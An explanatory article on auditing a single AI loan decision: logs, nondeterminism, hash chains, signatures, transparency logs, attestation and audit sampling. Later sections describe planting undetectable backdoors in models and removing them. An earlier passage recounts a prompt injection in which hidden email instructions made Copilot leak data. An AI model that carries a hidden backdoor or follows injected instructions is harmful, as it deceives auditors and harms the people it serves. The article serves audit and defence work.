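# Auditing AI decisions with model weights, API logs and signed records

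## What an AI decision leaves behind and what a reviewer needs to know

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system against a standard, such as a law or the operator's own policy. Many audits cover a system's general behaviour, such as its error rate over thousands of cases. A reviewer may also need to find out how one decision was made, after someone has complained or something has gone wrong. The reviewer then depends on what the decision left behind, mainly the model's weights, logs of its inputs and outputs, and signed records.

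Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Running a trained model on an input is called inference. Ordinary inference does not change the weights, so they contain no record of the cases the model has handled, and a reviewer needs logs to see that history. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which one company's software calls another's, and an API log records requests to a hosted model and its replies, with details such as time, account and model name. When a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, the full sequence of its messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results is called a transcript. A signed record is a log entry or a statement about the system's state that carries a cryptographic fingerprint and signature, so that later changes can be detected.

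*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against predefined standards. It distinguishes this from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and from explainability, which means making the system's workings understandable to people. A system can have one of these properties without the others. A bank that published a full description of its lending model but kept no record of individual cases would be transparent but very hard to audit. An opaque model with complete case records would be easier to audit. The paper's definition also includes the older notion of "reviewability", meaning thorough documentation plus access to system logs, which is the part that matters most for a single disputed decision.

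### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess personal loan applications. Another company hosts the model, and the bank sends it each application over the internet. The hosting company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. In March the model recommends refusing one application, a loan officer confirms the refusal, and the bank writes to the applicant. In September the applicant disputes the refusal.

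Before the applicant applied, someone at the bank wrote the model's standing instructions, known as a system prompt. These specify which lending policy to apply, which facts to ignore and how to format the verdict. The bank holds this text and edits it from time to time, so the reviewer needs the version used in March. The reviewer also needs the applicant's data as the model received it. The applicant has a copy of the form, but only the bank knows what its software extracted from it, and the credit agency's file may have changed since then.

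Before calling the model, the bank's software searches internal documents for relevant lending rules and adds the closest matches to the request, a step called retrieval. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a common logging standard still in development, makes recording the retrieved documents optional and specifies little more than an identifier and a relevance score for each, such as "doc_456, 0.87". If bank staff rewrote document 456 in June, the identifier now leads to a rule that the model never received. Under the standard, the instructions, input and output are also recorded only if the bank opts in, because they may contain personal data. A bank could therefore follow the standard and find in September that its record of the March call includes the model name, settings and word counts, but not the text the model received or produced.

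The weights stay with the provider. The reply sent to the bank, as described in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, contains an identifier, a time, a model name, the generated text and some usage counts. A customer may request a model by a general name and get a particular version of it, so OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as its examples. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns that behaviour can change between versions and recommends that customers pin one. Even then, the name in the reply is the provider's own statement, which the bank cannot check against the weights.

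The provider may keep its own log. OpenAI attaches an identifier to each request and also logs one chosen by the customer, if the customer sends it. The reviewer can use either identifier to match the two companies' entries, if neither company has deleted its copy by September. Some facts exist only on the provider's side, such as which hardware handled the request and what else that hardware was processing at the time.

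The bank's software then extracts the decision from the model's text. If the reply has the wrong format, the software may ask the model again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, lists retries, validation rules and fallback paths among the places where an outcome can change, and advises logging all of them. If the first reply in March was an approval with a missing bracket, and the bank kept only the second reply, the reviewer will never learn of that approval.

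The loan officer signs off last, leaving a name, a time and a click in the bank's case system. The click doesn't show whether the officer studied the file for ten minutes or cleared it in four seconds. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) asks operators to record human decisions along with the data, the model version and the outputs. It also warns that human supervision easily becomes a formality, and says that supervisors need the authority to reject or change a recommendation.

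By September, no one has the full record of the decision. The applicant has a form and a letter. The bank has the content of the case, if it chose to keep it. The provider has the weights, if it has not retired that version, and whatever it logged about the servers.

### Why the same application can get a different answer

An obvious way to test the March record is to replay it by running the same input through the same model and seeing whether the model refuses again. What the result proves depends on how a language model produces text.

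The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called temperature. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole step with the longer text.

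Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-service agent choosing among four next actions, each treated as a single token for simplicity. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
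| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the same weights and input produce a denial for about one customer in fifty and an order lookup for most of the others.

This randomness is repeatable in principle. The software draws from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal prove by induction that two copies of a model produce the same text if they have the same weights, software, input and generator state, and if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. At each step, the copies compute the same probabilities and make the same draw, so they pick the same token and begin the next step with the same text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the exact model version, the temperature and the seed among the details that investigators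 need to reconstruct an incident.

The assumption about arithmetic fails in practice. Even when an operator removes the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token, outputs from hosted models still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the variation mainly to servers processing several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. The token scores in a loan applicant's case can therefore shift very slightly depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

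Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and diverged further after that. When the company rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

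*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) can also change a model's answers, especially in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of processor and found that those near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. A model that outputs only a verdict will therefore probably give clear-cut loan applications the same verdict every time and vary only on borderline ones. This is much less certain for a model that first writes two pages of reasoning, because it passes through many uncertain tokens before reaching its verdict.

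*LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested repeatability on financial tasks, including a scenario about a bank's credit decisions. At temperature zero, two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were fully consistent. On tasks that involved retrieved documents, consistency fell to 75% for Llama-3.3-70B and 56% for Mistral-Medium. The paper concludes that larger models such as GPT-OSS-120B fail regulatory audit requirements no matter how the bank configures them. This looks too strong, because Thinking Machines got perfect consistency from a model nearly twice that size by changing the software that served it. A lending regulator also wouldn't need identical wording, since two refusals that differ only by a comma are the same decision.

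A bank that rents its model cannot make such changes to the server, and it has few settings to adjust. OpenAI used to let customers set a seed and gave them a "system fingerprint", a code that changed when the company altered its serving infrastructure. According to an archived OpenAI guide, outputs would mostly match if the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all matched. Microsoft cautioned its customers that some variation was not uncommon even then. OpenAI's current documentation for the same interface marks both features as deprecated.

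A replay that reproduces the March refusal supports the record, but one that doesn't proves little, because sampling or server load could account for the difference. A few hundred replays provide much stronger evidence than one. If 98% of them end in refusal, the March result was typical of the system. If only 2% do, the applicant was unlucky and has fairly good grounds for complaint. These replays are possible only if the bank kept the exact input and the provider still has the exact model version.

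### Five questions about the refusal

The applicant's dispute contains five separate questions, and good evidence on one of them may be useless for another.

1. Which system decided? This covers the model version, its settings and the bank's surrounding software.
2. What was it given? The reviewer needs the instructions, the applicant's data and the retrieved documents as they stood in March.
3. Is the record complete and unaltered? Completeness means that everything relevant went into the record to begin with, and integrity means that nobody has changed it since.
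4. Why did the system decide as it did? For instance, would a different postcode have produced an approval?
5. Who is answerable for the result?

The table gives what each kind of material could contribute in principle.

| Question | Weights | Logs | Signed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system decided? | A model to compare with the recorded output | The model's name, on the provider's word | A link between one model file and one run, if the provider built the system to create it |
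| What was it given? | Nothing | The main source, if someone switched on the recording of content | Protection for whatever the log already contains |
| Is the record complete and unaltered? | A rough check, through replay | Gaps and conflicts between two companies' logs | Strong evidence on alteration, much less on omission |
| Why did it decide so? | Experiments on the model's internal workings | The inputs, and any reasons the model wrote down | Nothing |
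| Who is answerable? | Nothing | Accounts, staff names and times | Proof of which key holder approved an entry |

Signed records have the narrowest use and are the easiest to overrate. If the bank's software logged the wrong income figure in March and signed the entry, the signature will still be valid in September even though the figure is wrong. More elaborate techniques, such as signed statements from a chip about the software loaded on it (attestation) or mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly (zero-knowledge proofs), mostly provide evidence of which system ran and do not explain its output.

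Many people would first look for an explanation in the model's written reasoning, if there is any. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep this reasoning for investigators, but caution that it does not always match the process that produced the answer. The bank may not have it, since the sample reply in OpenAI's documentation includes a count of reasoning tokens but not their text. Weights allow more direct tests, but the reviewer also needs the logs, because finding out why the model refused this applicant requires running it on the applicant's case.

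Ezell and colleagues describe an incident in which knowing the input was not enough to explain an AI system's behaviour. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Public information shows roughly what the assistant received, but not whether it failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults need different repairs, and Ezell and colleagues would want detailed logs, reasoning traces and the change history of Copilot's defences to tell which one occurred.

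Logs from outside the bank can help a reviewer check whether the bank's own log is complete. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that both the company that deploys an agent and the companies whose tools it uses can keep activity logs, which give different views of the same events. In the loan case, if the credit agency's log has two queries about the applicant in March and the bank's log has one, the reviewer can ask about the discrepancy.

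Records supply the facts about a decision, but who is answerable for it depends on law and contracts. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* divides responsibility among developers, data providers, model providers, deploying organisations, users in the field and regulators. A log can establish that a named officer confirmed the refusal at 10:42, but not whether the officer, the bank or the provider owes the applicant anything.

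### What a reviewer may be allowed to examine

What a reviewer can find out also depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the reviewer can only send inputs and see outputs, which is enough to resubmit the application with a different postcode and check whether the verdict changes. With white-box access, the reviewer can also examine the weights and the model's internal activity as it runs, and can usually retrain it. Grey-box access is anything in between. Ezell and colleagues think a serious enough incident can justify giving investigators grey-box or white-box access, using the same model version and running environment as in the incident.

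*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, argues that the right degree of access depends on the question, and that input and output data may be enough to find unlawful discrimination. NTIA calls this black-box access, a term that blurs the difference between having a file of past decisions and being able to query the model. The file shows how the bank treated its applicants in March, while querying the model shows how it behaves today, possibly in a newer version and without the bank's instructions. The file also exposes the personal data of every other applicant in it, a risk that NTIA illustrates with loans.

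A reviewer may also need access to documents and staff, which technical discussions tend to neglect. NTIA lists design decisions and governance controls among the things a rigorous inquiry could require. Verma and colleagues add that external auditors may examine datasets, technical documentation and system logs, and that the law may even require interviews. In the loan case, an interview might be the easiest evidence to get. The weights contain nothing about whether loan officers ever overrule the model, and the logs would show only how often they did, but an officer could explain what happens to those who try.

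## What mathematics can guarantee about models and records

The bank in the loan example controls its own log, so it could change the March entries before the reviewer sees them in September. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, can make such changes detectable. Each of its guarantees depends on some calculation being too hard for anyone to carry out, and usually also on someone keeping a key secret or behaving honestly. Mathematics also limits what a reviewer can conclude from a sample of clean decisions or from an inspection of the weights.

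### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter to a capital changes the result completely. Anyone can compute a file's hash quickly, and everyone gets the same answer. Finding two different files with the same hash, called a collision, should be practically impossible. For SHA-256, the best general method is to try about 2¹²⁸ files, a number with 39 digits.

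If the bank gives a reviewer the hash of a record in March, the reviewer can check in September that the record has not changed, without having seen it in between. A hash does not always keep the record secret, though. Someone with the hash of an applicant's income could hash every whole number up to a million and see which one matches. Well-designed systems add a long random number to personal data before hashing it.

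A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. A signing algorithm combines the private key with the record to produce a code, called the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. If one character of the record changes, the check fails. A good signature scheme is unforgeable, meaning that someone without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a new record, even after seeing many valid signatures.

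The signature identifies the key but not the person who used it. If twelve people in the bank's IT department can use the key, a valid signature shows only that one of them, or someone who stole the key, signed the record.

### A chain of three log entries

Signing each record separately does not protect the log as a whole, because the bank could delete a record along with its signature. A hash chain ties the entries together by feeding each hash into the next one:

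hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Three entries from the loan case might look like this.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41:07, bank sends application to model, income 31,400 | h₁ = H(h₀, entry₁) |
| 2 | 10:41:15, model recommends refusal, reason "postcode" | h₂ = H(h₁, entry₂) |
| 3 | 10:42:03, loan officer confirms refusal | h₃ = H(h₂, entry₃) |

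Suppose that after the complaint an employee changes the reason in entry 2 to "income too low" and leaves the hashes alone. The reviewer computes H(h₁, entry₂) from the new text, gets a value different from the stored h₂, and knows that someone has altered the log. A more careful employee also replaces h₂ with h₂′, the hash computed from the new text. The mismatch then moves to entry 3, because H(h₂′, entry₃) does not equal the stored h₃. So the employee replaces h₃ too, and the log passes every internal check. Even if a million entries followed, an ordinary computer could recompute their hashes in a few seconds.

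Only someone who kept the original h₃ can catch this last version of the edit. The bank's own signature on h₃ doesn't help, since the bank can sign the replacement with the same key.

This limit is easy to miss in formal proofs. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, designs signed records for settings such as clinical trials and financial compliance. Each record has a fixed number of hashes, *k*, which cover things like the inputs, outputs and configuration of one model call. Kao proves that

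chance of passing off a false record ≤ k × (chance of finding a collision) + (chance of forging a signature)

Both probabilities on the right are negligible for sound algorithms, so their sum is too. The attacker in this theorem does not hold the private key. It can request signatures on any events, and succeeds only by producing a valid record of an event for which it never requested a signature. A bank holds its own key, so it could sign an invented event without finding a collision or forging a signature. The theorem therefore establishes only that valid evidence came from whoever controls the key, which is weaker than Kao's remark that valid evidence can only originate from honest executions.

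### Finding one record among a million

To check an entry in a plain hash chain against a trusted final hash, the reviewer has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end. At a busy bank, this could mean handling the files of thousands of other applicants. A Merkle tree lets the reviewer check the entry without handling those files.

For eight records, the bank hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four new hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root. To prove that record 8 is in the tree, the bank supplies the hash of record 7, the combined hash of records 5 and 6, and the combined hash of records 1 to 4. The reviewer hashes record 8, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the outcome with the root. If they match, record 8 was in the tree when the bank computed the root, unless someone has found a collision.

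This proof takes three hashes for eight records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one record among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a billion records it takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The applicant in the loan case could receive the proof by email and learn nothing about anyone else's application, if the bank added a random number to each record before hashing it.

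A proof of inclusion doesn't show whether any records are missing from the log. If the model processed the application twice and the bank logged only the second attempt, the proof for the second attempt will still be valid. Some tree designs support proofs of non-inclusion, which could show that the log contains no other entry under the applicant's number. Even then, the model might have made another decision that was never logged.

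### Timestamps and public logs

Outsiders can detect an edit once the bank has given a hash to someone it does not control. For example, the bank could send its latest hash every midnight to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. In September the bank could not rewrite the March entries undetected, because the new hashes wouldn't match those the service signed in March.

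The bank can still rewrite a day's entries before midnight. The timestamp proves that an entry existed by a certain time, but the bank supplies the "10:41" inside it, and someone may have typed that at eleven in the evening. More frequent timestamps shorten the period in which the bank can rewrite or misdate an entry. The reviewer also has to trust the timestamping service not to backdate its signatures for the bank.

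Transparency logs reduce this reliance on one service by making the log open to inspection. Web browsers already use them to check the certificates that identify websites. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a general version, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as the standard RFC 9943. It was written mainly for software suppliers, but the design does not depend on the type of record. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to a log that it can only extend, and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains a proof of inclusion like the one for record 8, and anyone who has the service's public key can check it offline. Microsoft runs a ledger for signed code that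 uses receipts in this format.

A dishonest service could show one log to the bank and another to the regulator, which is called equivocation. Under RFC 9943, everyone with access must see the same entries in the same order and must be able to check the log against any receipts they hold. The applicant and the regulator can detect equivocation only by comparing the applicant's receipt with the log the regulator sees. If the two do not match, they have signed proof of the service's misconduct.

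The standard lets issuers submit a hash of a sensitive document, such as a loan file, instead of the document itself, so the public log need not contain any applicant's income.

Suppose the applicant's record passes all these tests in September, with a valid signature from the bank, a working proof of inclusion and a receipt dated March. If the hash function and signature schemes are secure and the service dated the receipt correctly, then someone with access to the bank's key approved exactly this text, the text existed by March, and nobody has changed it since. The tests do not show that the income figure was right, that the named model produced the recommendation, that the officer read the file, or that the bank registered every decision it made about this applicant. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements and can register some statements while withholding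 others.

They advise recipients to reject any signed statement without a receipt from a service they trust. A lending regulator could likewise treat a refusal letter as invalid unless it carries a receipt. The bank would then have to log every refusal it issues, but it could still leave out a discarded first attempt, because nobody outside the bank would expect a receipt for it.

### Records that several parties sign

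A bank finds it harder to omit an event from its records if another organisation holds signed evidence of it. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system built on this principle for networks of computers whose owners don't trust each other. In the loan case, the bank, the model provider and the credit agency form such a network.

Each party keeps its own log as a hash chain. Before the bank sends an application to the provider, it logs the message, signs the resulting hash and attaches the signed hash to the message. The provider logs the message on arrival and sends back a signed hash of its own. Each side now holds a signed hash that commits the other to a log containing the exchange. If the bank later removes the entry, it cannot produce a log that matches the signed hash the provider holds. The bank also cannot invent a message from the provider, because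 an entry for a received message must include the sender's signature.

The bank might try to keep two logs, one for the provider and one for the credit agency. To prevent this, the parties pass the commitments they receive to the bank's witnesses, other participants assigned to check it. The witnesses pick an early commitment and a late one and ask for all the entries in between. Only a single unbroken chain can fit every commitment the bank has signed. The witnesses then replay the logged inputs through a reference copy of the bank's software and compare the results with the logged outputs.

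Haeberlen and colleagues prove two things about this arrangement. First, if a party breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest participant, directly or through a chain of messages, then every honest participant eventually either has checkable evidence against a faulty party or permanently suspects one that won't answer questions. The faulty party may be an accomplice who hid the original fault. Second, no honest participant ever obtains valid proof of misconduct against another honest one, and an honest party that falls under suspicion can clear itself by answering.

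The proof requires that messages between honest parties eventually arrive, that the hash function is secure, that each party has one identity tied to one key, and that nobody can forge an honest party's signature. The software must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs, and the witnesses must have a reference copy of it. Each party must also either be honest or have at least one honest witness. Diligence matters too, since *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) points out that PeerReview does not cope with selfish participants who fail to do their share of the work.

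Determinism is the hardest of these to meet, because a hosted language model can give a different answer on replay without misconduct. One workaround is to treat the model's reply as an outside input and replay only the bank's software. The witnesses could then establish whether the bank extracted the verdict correctly and followed its retry rules, but they would learn nothing about the model.

False inputs also escape detection. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Other participants can discover the false report only with information from elsewhere, such as a second station. A wrong income figure is the same kind of fault. PeerReview also compares behaviour with a specification, so it cannot detect a problem when a bank faithfully applies an unlawful lending rule.

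Haeberlen and colleagues allow parties to delete old log entries, but warn that a fault may go undetected if evidence of it turns up after the deletion. They recommend keeping logs for at least some months. In the loan case, the dispute begins six months after the decision, so a bank that deleted its entries after three months would leave the reviewer with little to check.

### When the cryptography weakens

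All these guarantees assume that nobody can find hash collisions or forge signatures, and such assumptions sometimes fail. The 2007 version of PeerReview used the hash function SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

AI systems have recently added to the pressure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens a proposed signature scheme called HAWK. No production system was affected. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum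 standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called on operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Both AI companies plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027.

Breaking a signature scheme also casts doubt on old audit records. If someone works out how to forge the bank's signatures in 2030, they can produce a refusal dated March 2026 that passes every signature check. Genuine old signatures then lose their value as evidence, because nobody can distinguish them from forgeries. The bank can prevent this by having a timestamping service sign its old records again under a newer scheme before the old one fails. If the records are in a Merkle tree, a single new signature on the root covers a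 million of them, as long as the hash function is still sound.

### Proving which model ran

None of the methods described so far connects a record to a particular set of weights, so a customer who doubts that the answers came from the named model can only test them statistically. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can provide stronger evidence.

RFC 9943 takes its definition of attestation from NIST, and it has two steps. A device signs measurements stored in its hardware, and the requester checks the signature and the measurements. A measurement here is a hash of software or data that the device has loaded. The chip manufacturer installs a private key in each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. If the provider's chip signs a measurement that matches the hash of the approved weights file, the reviewer has evidence that a genuine chip loaded that file.

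The reviewer has to trust the manufacturer to make the chip properly and protect the keys, and assume that nobody has broken into the chip's isolated area. The reviewer also needs to know in advance which hash belongs to the approved model. An attestation that a chip loaded certain weights on Monday morning does not show that those weights handled the applicant's request that afternoon. To link the two, the measured software must itself sign the request and the reply.

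"Attestation" has a second meaning in auditing. An international standard quoted in RFC 9943 defines it as a statement that a product or process has been shown to meet specified requirements. A consultant's letter would qualify, even if no chip was involved.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a standard illustration, you want to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, are different colours, without revealing which is which. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, and either swaps them or doesn't. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still does not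 know which one is red.

For an AI model, the provider first publishes a hash of its weights. It later proves a statement of this form:

There are weights *w* such that hash(*w*) is the published value and the model with weights *w* turns input *x* into output *y*.

The reviewer can check the proof without seeing *w*. The statement being proved must specify the arithmetic exactly and, if the software uses random draws, fix the seed. The proof depends on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, not on trust in a chip maker. Some versions also require that whoever generated the initial parameters destroyed the secret numbers they used. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model.

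Both methods can show that the provider did not swap in a cheaper model, if the reviewer has the right hash. They do not show that *x* was the applicant's true data, that the bank acted on *y*, or that the weights were any good.

### What a clean sample can establish

Reviewers rarely read a whole log. More often they draw a random sample of decisions and examine each one. Suppose that they examine *n* decisions and find no faults. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

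(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The bound for 300 clean decisions is 1%. If 1% of the bank's decisions were faulty, or 1,000 a year for a bank that makes 100,000, a sample of 300 would still come out clean about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). To lower the bound to 0.1%, the reviewer would need 3,000 clean decisions. If one of the original 300 were faulty, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

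This calculation assumes that the reviewer chooses the cases at random and recognises any fault in them. It also covers only the decisions in the log. If the bank left out 2,000 bad decisions, no sample from the log will include them. Signed records help with part of this problem. If the bank publishes the Merkle root of its log before the reviewer draws the sample, it can't later alter the chosen cases without being detected.

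The bound applies to the system's overall fault rate and is almost no help in judging one disputed refusal. Suppose the bank's software misreads the income of everyone who is paid in two currencies, and these people make up 0.5% of applicants. A random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them. The reviewer might then correctly report a fault rate below 1%, even though every applicant in this group was judged on the wrong income. Someone who disputes a refusal is also not a random draw from the log, because people who received a bad decision are more likely to complain.

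The same formula is more useful when the reviewer replays the one disputed case many times. If 300 replays of the March application all end in refusal, the reviewer can conclude, at the same confidence level, that the model would approve that input less than 1% of the time, but not that refusal was the right answer.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

Sampling is a poor way to find faults that someone has hidden on purpose. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only on inputs with a secret feature chosen by whoever installed it. If one input in a million has that feature by chance, the reviewer would need about three million test cases for a 95% chance of including one. Inspecting the weights seems to avoid this problem.

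*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can install a backdoor that no feasible method can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The paper's motivating example is a bank that hires another company to train its loan model. The company could sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval, and the bank's tests would find nothing wrong.

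The result for full access covers two simple kinds of model. One uses a technique called random Fourier features, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. Modern language models have dozens of layers and a different design. For the first kind of model, the proof also assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve in a realistic time. For the second, it assumes the same about finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. A separate result by Goldwasser and colleagues covers any model, but only against reviewers with black-box access.

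*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-access result to some networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses the input, the remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. For these networks, even unlimited computing power would barely help a reviewer distinguish an altered model from an honest one. The backdoor has a narrower effect than the one in the 2022 paper, since it makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier extension to language models as far from practical, and it requires even the honest models to have an artificial structure.

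These proofs rule out any general method for certifying that models are clean, unless their underlying assumptions are false. They do not show that an ordinary commercial language model can hide a backdoor from every inspection. A reviewer who inspects the bank's weights and finds nothing suspicious can report that the methods used found no backdoor, but not that the model has none.

How the backdoor got into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. These attackers can install a secret rule only if training can learn it from the labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that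 both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor, which access to the weights does not supply. The result also does not establish whether a reviewer would notice the backdoor at all.

Another defence would be for the provider to prove that it trained the model correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, for example by having the customer supply them. It would also require a standard training procedure, which is harder to arrange when the customer is paying for the provider's expertise.

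### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a model's hidden behaviour without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The paper builds on an older method for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 45 safely, you can pick a random number, say 61, and ask the program for 27 + 61, which gives 88, and for 45 − 61, which gives 84 after wrapping around. You then ask for 88 + 84, which gives 72, the right answer. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. This works even if someone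 deliberately made the program get 27 + 45 wrong, because the procedure would hardly ever give it that input.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for machine learning models if the correct answers closely follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a certain class of yes-or-no rules that includes small decision trees. This condition applies only to the task, so the methods work even if the model was built maliciously. The defender doesn't need the weights. A traditional credit score, which adds up points for income, debts and payment history, might meet the condition. Nobody has shown that a language model's reading of a full loan file does, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

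Such a method would also be of limited use in a dispute over a past decision. It is designed to give answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, but not to recover the correct answer in each case. If the cleaned system approved the applicant in September, the bank would have reason to reconsider the refusal, but the reviewer still couldn't tell whether the refusal came from a backdoor or an ordinary mistake by the original model.

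## Controlled experiments on auditors with and without access to weights

The backdoor proofs rule out a general method for certifying weights as clean, but they don't show how much access to weights helps in auditing ordinary models. Researchers have measured this by giving auditors models with known faults and varying what the auditors could examine. The results are relevant to a disagreement about access that two papers set out in 2024.

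### Whether queries are enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor with only black-box access will miss too much. An AI system accepts so many inputs that the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and misses rare failures. A company that knows the test cases can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also test the service only as a whole. In the loan case, they would not show whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter the provider had placed around it.

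White-box access lets the auditor study activity inside the network and fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

Cen and Alur (2024) concluded in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Their main argument is that a response to a query, such as a refused application, is certainly the system's behaviour, while a suspicious pattern in the training data may never have affected a decision. Queries also protect trade secrets, cost less, work on any type of model and let auditors test hypothetical cases. Cen and Alur accept that auditors cannot learn about the developers' intentions or working practices from queries, and that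 some audits need more access.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since both tie the right degree of access to the purpose of the audit. They differ on how often weights would expose something that queries miss, which experiments can test.

### A hidden objective and four teams

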